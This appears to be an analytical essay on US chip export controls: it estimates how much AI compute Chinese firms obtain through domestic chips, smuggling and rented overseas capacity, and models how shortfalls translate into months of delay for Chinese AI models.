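The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. That is right only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. Some errors should cancel. For example, if a Malaysian company cannot account for its servers, they may be in China or in a data center that rents to Chinese customers, and moving them from one row to the other doesn't change the total.

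Those servers are also the most likely source of double counting. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes chips that Megaspeed imported and Nvidia could not find, and Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies. An analyst who added that estimate to someone else's rental figure could count the same machines twice. Ascends that contain Taiwanese processor dies or stockpiled Korean memory should be counted only as Chinese chips, and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong shouldn't be counted under any route until someone can use them. ChinaTalk's count omits gaming and workstation cards, although Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million of them this year.

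The choice of unit affects the total about as much as any of this. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100e, but it also says the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the total from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as 77 percent of an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs 60 percent as well. Using 60 percent would lower the total by about 110,000 H100e.

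ChinaTalk's second estimate starts from how much computing Chinese companies use. It puts the inference they run at any moment at 237,000 H100e. Deployed inference chips are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this takes 431,000 H100e of chips, and training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are in service at a given moment, since many are in transit, being installed or in reserve. This implies that China has bought 2.8 million H100e. The total would be 1.9 million if 30 percent were in service and 5.6 million if 10 percent were.

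This calculation seems to allow for idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are deployed but idle. The compute in use at a given moment is about 271,000 H100e, made up of 237,000 for inference and a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half the published figure. The two ChinaTalk writers did not share their results until both had finished, so they did not arrange the match, but it is weak confirmation. The second estimate also measures only what Chinese companies used while the controls were in force, so it cannot serve as the counterfactual, although ChinaTalk calls it a demand-side estimate.

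A Chinese industry forecast allows another rough check. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur project that China will have 2,576.5 exaflops of "intelligent computing power" in 2026, up 87.9 percent, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. (An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second.) That implies about 1,370 exaflops in 2025. If IDC measured at 16 bits, this equals 1.4 million H100s, almost the same as ChinaTalk's total for legal purchases and Chinese chips. If it measured at 8 bits, this equals only 700,000. The article does not give the number format, so the check is only as reliable as the guess about which one IDC used.

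### Why the published shares differ

IFP estimates China's total compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that IFP attributes 24 percent of the total to remote access and 22 percent to smuggling. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, presents a new model that puts rented compute at about 1.2 million H100e, or about a fifth of the total. That implies a total of about 6 million.

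| Estimate | Total (H100e) | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.03 million (36%) | 0.45 million (16%) |
| IFP, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1.1 million (24%) | 1.0 million (22%) |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million | 1.2 million (20%) | Not given |

The three estimates of the amount of rented compute are close together, but its share of the total falls from more than a third to a fifth because the total doubles. Multiplying ChinaTalk's old share by its new total would give 2.2 million rented H100e, nearly twice ChinaTalk's own figure.

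The estimates differ most for smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At the ratios of H100e to power that Epoch AI found in Johor, 1.5 gigawatts supports between 1 and 2 million H100e, depending on the chip generation. Using this range in ChinaTalk's April table would raise the total to between 3.4 and 4.4 million.

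The shares also depend on which compute the analyst counts. In November ChinaTalk looked separately at clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the kind that frontier training needs, and rented compute made up a third of those. Similarly, CNAS's median estimates for 2024 put smuggled chips at 10 percent of China's training capacity (range 1 to 40 percent) but 6 percent of its inference capacity (range 1 to 30 percent). A control on smuggling or renting therefore removes a larger share of the compute used to train new models than the overall split implies.

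### The counterfactual drives the answer

Nobody has published a standard figure for the compute China would have had without export controls. If it was 5 million H100e, the 2.8 million that Chinese companies have is 56 percent of it. If it was 10 million, they have 28 percent. The table also gives the replacement rate, assuming that controlled chips would have supplied 95 percent of that compute.

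| Actual compute | Kept, of 5 million | Replaced, of 5 million | Kept, of 10 million | Replaced, of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 36% | 33% | 18% | 14% |
| 2.8 million | 56% | 54% | 28% | 24% |
| 4.8 million | 96% | 96% | 48% | 45% |

The cells are illustrations, not estimates. Across ChinaTalk's full range of uncertainty about actual compute, the result varies by a factor of less than three. Doubling the counterfactual halves the share of compute kept, and there is much less evidence about the right counterfactual than about actual compute.

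McGuire writes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide at the time of ChinaTalk's April count, so a similar share for China would have been 4 to 5 million. That makes 5 million a reasonable guess for what China would have bought without the controls, though Nvidia's revenue before the controls included many gaming chips. Ten million would have been half of the world's stock, which is hard to believe for that date.

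Chinese companies' budgets are a worse guide to how much compute they would have without the controls, because the controls themselves reduce Chinese spending. McGuire gives the lack of chips as the main reason Chinese budgets are so low. By McGuire's figures, American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones. The United States holds about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, or 14 million of the 20 million, so an estimate based on spending would give Chinese companies a seventh of that, or 2 million. That would mean they have more compute now than they would have had without the controls.

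A counterfactual also goes out of date. The world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a Chinese counterfactual of 5 million at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 10 million by autumn 2026, and IFP's 4.6 million would be 45 percent of it. An analyst who compared 4.6 million with the old 5 million would get 92 percent, and might wrongly conclude that the controls had stopped working.

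### What the total implies about elasticities

Model B, in which equally good chips are scarce, can turn these totals into a statement about elasticities. Rearranging its formula for the compute a buyer keeps gives

η ÷ ε = ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(C₁ ÷ C₀) − 1

where η is the supply elasticity of the remaining sources and ε is the demand elasticity. With 2.8 million H100e kept out of 5 million, the ratio is about 0.4 if controlled chips would have supplied 55 percent of the compute, and about 4 if they would have supplied 95 percent. With a demand elasticity of 1, the remaining sources look almost fixed in the first case and very responsive in the second.

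The right share to use is Nvidia's share of accelerators sold in China before the controls. Its 2025 share, 55 percent according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, had already fallen because of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the earlier share at 90 percent, and Huang recalls 95 percent. Using 90 percent lowers the ratio from about 4 to 3. So if the 5 million is right, the ratio is probably between 3 and 4.

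If the counterfactual is 10 million instead, the ratio is 1.4 with a 95 percent share and negative with a 55 percent share. It is negative in the second case because the other sources alone would have provided 4.5 million, which is more than Chinese companies have in total. A negative ratio means the assumptions are inconsistent with each other.

Totals alone give only the ratio of the supply elasticity to the demand elasticity. A ratio of 4 fits a supply elasticity of 4 with a demand elasticity of 1, or 2 with 0.5. Estimating each elasticity separately also requires a price. If compute costs Chinese buyers twice as much as others on average, the demand elasticity is 0.8 and the supply elasticity, with a 95 percent share, is about 3.5. All of these numbers combine several years of purchases under changing rules, and they rest on the assumption that Beijing's import decisions were responses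 to price. I would not use them in a forecast without that warning. Their safest use is to test whether someone's claims about prices, shares and totals are consistent with each other.

### Closing one route raises the pressure on the rest

The routes compete to serve the same buyers, so closing one raises the price on the others. Suppose buyers get 100 units of compute a year at a price of 1, with 40 coming from Chinese chips, 35 from rentals, 20 from smuggled chips and 5 from permitted foreign chips. Suppose also that the supply elasticity is 0.1 for Chinese chips, 1 for smuggled chips and zero for permitted ones, and that the demand elasticity is 1. The government first stops the rentals, then the smuggling.

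| | Price | Chinese | Rented | Smuggled | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes open | 1.00 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Rentals stopped | 1.36 | 41 | 0 | 27 | 5 | 73 |
| Smuggling stopped too | 2.08 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 48 |

Stopping 35 units of rentals reduces buyers' total compute by 27, to 73, because smugglers deliver more when the price rises. Stopping the smuggling as well reduces the total by another 25, although smugglers originally delivered only 20. Enforcement against smuggling therefore removes more compute after the rental rule than before it. If the government stops the rentals and holds smuggling at its old level, the total falls to 67 instead of 73.

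When the rule appeared, McGuire made the same point without the arithmetic. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, he predicted that smugglers would move from Malaysia to countries the new license requirements do not name, perhaps Nepal or Bhutan. He thought rented compute would move from Johor to Northern Virginia, because the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

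Chinese companies had responded to earlier closures by switching routes. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia cut its list of authorized Asian buyers by more than half, which pushed Chinese companies toward leasing. After the White House said that Moonshot had used Blackwells in Thailand, the company held talks about clusters of 8,000 or more in Europe. A consultant suggests in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* that middlemen might now lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. The rental rule applies in both countries, so the middlemen would have to hide the customer. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* call such arrangements risky and doubt that they can supply clusters big enough to train new models.

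Closing some routes also reduces the supply from others. The November rule also tightened the terms on which foreign foundries can make chips for Chinese designers, and ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. China's own designers will supply at most 3.5 million accelerators this year, about 1 million of them from factories abroad. If those orders stop, the designers who placed them will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. In the example, that would cut the 40 Chinese units just when buyers needed more of them.

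Beijing could replace a large part of any rental loss within weeks, without any change in price, by letting the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland. About 600,000 were there in early November, with roughly half as much compute as Chinese companies rent abroad. Letting them in would also make the rental rule look weaker than it is.

The rule's reach is also uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule actually stops will delay China's frontier compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The exemption for recommender systems could let a good deal of rented compute through. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, whose short-video business relies heavily on recommender systems.

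### A forecast that missed

In early 2026 it was reasonable to expect licensed H200s to become China's main source of new chips. One forecast from that time put China's acquisitions for the year at 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. It expected about 60 percent to be legally imported H200s, about 25 percent to be Ascends made in China, and the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. At 2.27 H100s to a B300, the H200s would have supplied about 436,000 H100-equivalents.

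Washington then licensed about twice that many advanced chips, but few entered the mainland. If five large companies had 10,000 each in early November, China had received 50,000, or about a ninth of the forecast. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, 880,000 H100e, is nearly five times the 182,000 that the forecast allowed for Ascends made in China, and more than it allowed for all routes combined. TrendForce also underestimated Chinese makers' share of the country's high-end market. In December 2025 it forecast about 50 percent for 2026, and it later raised this to nearly 90 percent.

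Both forecasts treated H200 imports as a matter for buyers and sellers. In practice, the chips needed permission from two governments, either of which could cut imports to almost nothing. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that 700,000 chips arrive and a 40 percent chance that none do. The expected number is 420,000, which will not arrive in either case. For a route like this, publishing two totals, one with imports allowed and one with them blocked, is better than publishing a single expected share. The Ascend error had a different cause. The forecast assumed that high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei's output, but Huawei partly avoided that limit by shipping a chip with slower memory.

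### Redirected or reduced

Jensen Huang has long argued that restrictions fuel the rise of Chinese rivals (The Korea Times, *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, 2026). Events before the November rule support part of his argument. IFP projected that American-designed chips would still provide about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027. If so, years of controls would have done more to change who owned the chips, where they were and what they cost than to keep American compute from Chinese developers.

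Events since the rule support the other part. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and related services in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of it to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money, partly to their own chips. This money pays for the engineers, software and factories that will weaken the next control. The research firm Rhodium Group had already questioned the US policy assumption that controls would throttle China's own chip production in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

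McGuire argues that Huawei would be far too small to replace the denied compute even if it sold everything it made. Under his aggressive assumptions, which double the highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, its compute falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Even if it made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, its compute would be less than half of Nvidia's. Meanwhile, the need for compute is growing much faster than Chinese output, as the largest training runs have used about 4.2 times more compute each year since 2018. IFP argues that if memory and factories limit Chinese output, an American chip sold to China adds to the country's total compute instead of displacing a Chinese chip. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would have given China more compute in 2026 than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

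The two camps mostly agree about 2026, since neither disputes that Chinese factories are short of capacity now. McGuire's comparison with Nvidia's total output overstates the gap in replacing denied compute, because China would never have bought all of that output. Huawei's 880,000 H100e are about 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million this year. If China had bought 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's output, Huawei would replace 15 to 19 percent of those purchases, which still leaves a large shortfall.

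They disagree about the years after that, and in particular about what would have happened to Chinese chipmaking without the controls. Rhodium Group's scenarios in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, make this easy to see. They compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. By 2030 the American lead is:

| | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
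|---|---|---|
| Washington trades access for concessions | 5 times | 3 times |
| Washington enforces strictly | 17 times | 5 times |

The case for the controls is that strict enforcement leaves China with less compute in either column, about 70 percent less if its output grows slowly and 40 percent less if it grows quickly, assuming the American total is the same. But if strict enforcement is what makes Chinese output grow quickly, and it would otherwise have grown slowly, the choice is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the American lead is 5 times in both. Huang's argument fails if Beijing would have built the factories regardless, because it depends on the controls causing most of the difference between the columns.

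Beijing would probably have supported domestic chips even without the controls. It kept out most H200s although Chinese companies wanted them. Private demand for domestic chips did depend partly on the controls, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now moving their budgets because of an American rule.

For 2027, Rhodium Group expects that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licenses, would double the American lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times. If the American total didn't change, Chinese firms would have half the compute they would have without strict enforcement. The illustrative market above also loses about half its compute when both rentals and smuggling stop. Rhodium Group evidently expects Chinese factories to replace very little of the lost compute in the first year.

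The shift in company budgets is compatible with this, because companies can move money to other chips without replacing the country's lost compute. If SMIC cannot expand production, every extra Ascend that Tencent buys is one that another Chinese company goes without. Tencent's own replacement rate may then be high while the country's is close to zero. The companies most likely to lose out are laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no advertising or shopping business to pay for chips. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on data centers abroad. Alibaba can at least use its own chips.

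Total spending is a better test of whether Chinese buyers are switching suppliers than any one company's orders. If they were, their total budget would hold steady or grow, since domestic compute costs more. But Freedom Bunker's account of the Reuters report describes AI investment by Chinese cloud companies as slowing and Tencent's overall spending in 2027 as falling below this year's. In Model B, a higher price would explain lower spending only if the demand elasticity is above 1. The other explanation is that buyers have the money but cannot find the chips. Either would mean less compute in 2027, though none of the three companies has settled its budget, and all are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

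## From lost compute to lost capability

If Washington enforces its rules strictly, Rhodium Group's projections imply that Chinese firms will have about half the compute in 2027 that they would otherwise have. This will not halve the quality of their models. Developers use compute to run experiments, train models and serve users, and a shortage affects each differently.

### Experiments, training and deployment

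Experiments help developers find better algorithms, which get more useful work out of the same chips. Halving the compute for experiments usually slows this progress by less than half, because parallel teams duplicate some work and developers can drop their least promising ideas first.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability multiplies the training compute required. If each step takes five times the compute of the last, two steps take 25 times, and a developer with half the compute is less than half a step behind.

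The loss can be estimated from time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled human would take on tasks the model completes half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines METR's finding that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 with an estimate that 46 percent of such growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, halving it would shorten the horizon by about 36 percent. For example, a ten-hour horizon would fall to about 6.4 hours.

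In deployment, by contrast, half the chips generate half as many tokens, so a company must turn away users, slow its service or offer a smaller model. It loses less than half the value only because it can drop the least valuable requests first.

How much a chip shortage hurts training also depends on the stage. Pretraining builds a model's general abilities from huge amounts of text, and post-training refines how it performs particular tasks. OpenAI's published figures on how well its pretrained models predict text show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In the blog commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes that most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. The figures cover one company and a small amount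 of test text, but they suggest that a developer short of chips for large pretraining runs could keep up more easily in 2024 than it can now.

### Turning a shortfall into months

Suppose capability depends on effective training compute, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that always has a share k of the compute it would otherwise have had reaches each level of capability late by

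delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ k) ÷ (g_C + g_E)

Here g_C and g_E are the yearly growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, in natural logarithms, so fivefold growth is ln 5, or 1.61. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth to get 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. For training compute, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate of about fivefold growth a year. It also uses a slower rate of 2.5-fold, because training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. The slower rate is the growth in new AI computing capacity since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

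| Share of compute kept | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 56% | 2.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months | 4.5 months |
| 28% | 6.0 months | 8.3 months |
| 10% | 10.9 months | 15.1 months |

The 56 and 28 percent rows show the share of their compute that Chinese companies keep if they would have had 5 million or 10 million H100e, respectively, without the controls.

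Efficiency growth is the least certain input. Tadepalli's estimates range from 0.42 to 2.02. At the faster rate of compute growth, losing half the compute causes a delay of 4.1 months with the low estimate and 2.3 months with the high one. Tadepalli's main source also measures the falling cost of running models rather than training them. Faster efficiency growth shortens the delay because the developer makes up the missing factor of two sooner, but each month of delay then means a larger difference in capability.

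A delay in compute is longer than the resulting delay in capability. At fivefold growth, a developer with half the compute is 5.2 months behind in compute but only 3.3 months behind in capability, because its algorithms keep improving in the meantime. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate for the rental rule is a delay in compute of a little over a month for every tenth of rented compute the rule stops.

The formula assumes the shortfall stays proportionally constant. If an American laboratory's compute grows fivefold a year and a Chinese one's grows only 2.5-fold, the Chinese laboratory falls another 3.3 months behind every year. The formula also assumes a shortage doesn't slow algorithmic progress. If running fewer experiments halved efficiency growth, the developer would lose a further 2.2 months a year. A lasting difference in growth rates can therefore put a developer years behind, whereas a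 one-time loss of chips delays it by a few months.

### Researchers in place of compute

A laboratory with fewer chips can hire more researchers, who may design experiments more carefully and so need to run fewer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate how well researchers can replace compute, using a CES function of research compute and labor. Their σ therefore measures substitution between these two inputs rather than between two kinds of chip.

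Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 yearly observations, although the years they list add up to 25. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory should use more of it per employee. They therefore estimate σ as the coefficient in a regression of the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute, with a separate constant for each company.

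Much of the data is rough. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu estimate research compute as a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024, and apply it to every company and year.

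When research compute is measured directly, σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measure compute as the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run (research compute divided by training compute), and with that measure they estimate σ at −0.10.

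The estimated σ of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.18 by one method and 0.42 by another. A negative σ would mean that laboratories shift toward an input because it has become relatively more expensive, which a cost-minimizing company would not do. A σ of zero means that a laboratory needs a fixed number of experiments per researcher. With the larger standard error, values up to about 0.7 would also fit the data.

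The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages double, the price of compute falls by 90 percent, and a laboratory uses 1,000 times as much compute per employee. Compute is now 20 times cheaper relative to wages, so σ is 2.3. But if the largest training runs also use 1,000 times as much compute, a frontier-scale experiment costs 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per employee, so σ is zero.

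Neither estimate is secure. By setting research compute at a third of training compute, Whitfill and Wu assume that every laboratory can afford a third of one frontier-scale experiment, whatever its price. This assumption probably pushes σ toward zero, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The coefficient on the direct measure changed when they allowed for the size of training runs, which should not have happened if that measure were right. The table shows their main results and some of their checks.

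| Version | Compute measured directly | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Using only the wage differences that local pay levels explain | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say the checks give results qualitatively similar to the main ones. But when they change how they calculate compute prices, the direct estimate falls below 1, so compute and researchers are complements in that version too.

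Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and says nobody knows whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. It proposes that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

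Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Tadepalli's model covers the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for experiments, so 0.61 serves here only as an intermediate value.

The next table shows what each value implies for a laboratory that spends equally on compute and researchers and then loses some of its compute.

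| σ | Research output after losing half the compute | Researchers needed to make up for it | Research output after losing 90 percent | Researchers needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 1.6 times as many | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 0.61 | 68% | 3.6 times as many | 21% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 50% | No number is enough | 10% | No number is enough |

If σ is 2.58, a Chinese laboratory could offset even a severe control by hiring more researchers, and China has plenty of engineers. If σ is near zero, a control slows research in proportion to the compute it removes, and hiring doesn't help. The table is more reliable for small losses because the estimates mostly describe how unrestricted companies responded to gradual price changes. Only DeepSeek, with two years of data, worked under the chip controls.

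A near-zero σ may be too pessimistic for a laboratory that is behind. Such a laboratory can run experiments at the scale of its own smaller models and skip compute-intensive tests of methods that American laboratories have already shown to work.

The growing use of AI to do research complicates the choice, because AI labor requires inference compute. A laboratory that replaces experiments with AI labor is therefore substituting one kind of compute for another. This could still help a Chinese laboratory, since Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to training, but only if it can get enough of them.

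### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This reasonably approximates a comparison of the United States and China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

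The gap is wider in some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

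The choice of tests explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months, on the Artificial Analysis index, which Raschka also uses. But CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of the older GPT-5.2.

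A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. If time horizons double every 131 days, a model 93 days behind the leader can handle tasks about 61 percent as long as the leader can, and a model six months behind can handle tasks 38 percent as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger difference.

The compute shares of the two countries predict a larger gap than any of these general measures except the private benchmarks. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and applying the formula for delay to that ratio gives a delay of 9 to 13 months. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, at ChinaTalk's ratio of rented to domestic compute, lowers the delay to 7 to 10 months. The comparison is crude because each country's compute is spread over many companies, and much of it never trains a leading model.

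### What else affects the gap

Chinese developers also benefit from American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. It calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese laboratories can also copy efficiency gains that American ones have proven, train on the same specialized data more cheaply, and pick up ideas from blog posts or conversations.

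By the formula, seven months of progress is equivalent to a three- to fourfold increase in compute. A Chinese laboratory that learns from an American model benefits from the compute used to train that model, without importing or renting the chips. The observed gap understates how much less China could achieve alone, so a small gap is weak evidence that the chip controls have failed.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to any one model. Anthropic said in September it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to architectural changes and claims 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. Independent tests found the model much weaker in cybersecurity and mathematics than on popular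 benchmarks, which could be a sign of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation explains some of the gains but far from all of them, since Moonshot had also built a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The review puts K3 about six months behind the leaders, with its post-training closer to theirs than its pretraining.

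A lag can also come from a company's spending, strategy or skill. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although no export control limits Amazon's chips. Analysts at Gavekal Technologies, a research service, list trouble turning models into revenue among the pressures on Chinese developers, alongside the chip rules and the crackdown on distillation. This is less of a problem for the largest companies. Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

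China has millions of science and engineering graduates, and a skilled team gets more out of the same chips. A small capability gap could therefore mean that Chinese researchers are unusually good rather than that they have enough compute.

Benchmarks also measure how good a company's best model is, not how many people can use it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose to the top of global leaderboards after its release in July 2025, but within days the company acknowledged complaints that the model was painfully slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the chip shortage helps explain why Chinese companies release their models openly, since American hosting companies can then serve users that the developers cannot.

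Kimi K3 is even harder to run. The Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* estimates the gap at 4.4 months, but its recommended setup for K3 needs at least 64 accelerators. The best open model that fits on one server scores about 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best open model of any size was three points behind the closed leader. If an American and a Chinese developer had equally good models but the Chinese developer had a seventh of the chips, it could serve about a seventh as many users, and the benchmark would show no gap.

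### Delays since November 2026

Chinese developers began to report delays as soon as the rental rule appeared. On November 18, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably slow development of the company's next model in the near term. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected little effect on cloud revenue, because the cloud business mostly runs inference and Tencent's more efficient models need a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*). Both were speaking to investors, so they had reason to play down the harm to revenue but little reason to exaggerate the delay.

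Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Reuters reported on November 26 that the model was late and that the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The rule probably did not cause the original delay, since data centers that already served Chinese customers could keep serving them until February. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation.

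Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A person familiar with its operations estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, about six months later than its past schedule suggests. By the formula, a six-month delay corresponds to losing 60 to 72 percent of its training compute, which is plausible for a company that prefers to rent compute abroad.

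A chip shortage can delay a model's release or reduce its capability. Moonshot could train its originally planned model for longer on fewer chips, or release a weaker one on time. An analyst who looks only at release dates would see a long delay in the first case and none in the second, although the shortage is the same.

Policies other than chip controls can also delay a model. Semafor reported in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) that Beijing's encouragement of Huawei chips contributed to the delay of DeepSeek's R2.

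The rental rule and the crackdown on distillation came so close together that a wider gap in 2027 could be due to either. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom Lin quotes, suggests a way to tell them apart. He expects that reduced access to American models' outputs will affect post-training in the near term, and so the intermediate releases. Less rented compute should mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

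Z.ai's recent releases fit the second pattern so far. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, while the much larger GLM-5.5 remained unfinished. This evidence covers only one company in one month, and the safeguards against distillation may have slowed both models. Moonshot's releases will be harder to interpret, because the company has reportedly responded to the safeguards by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.
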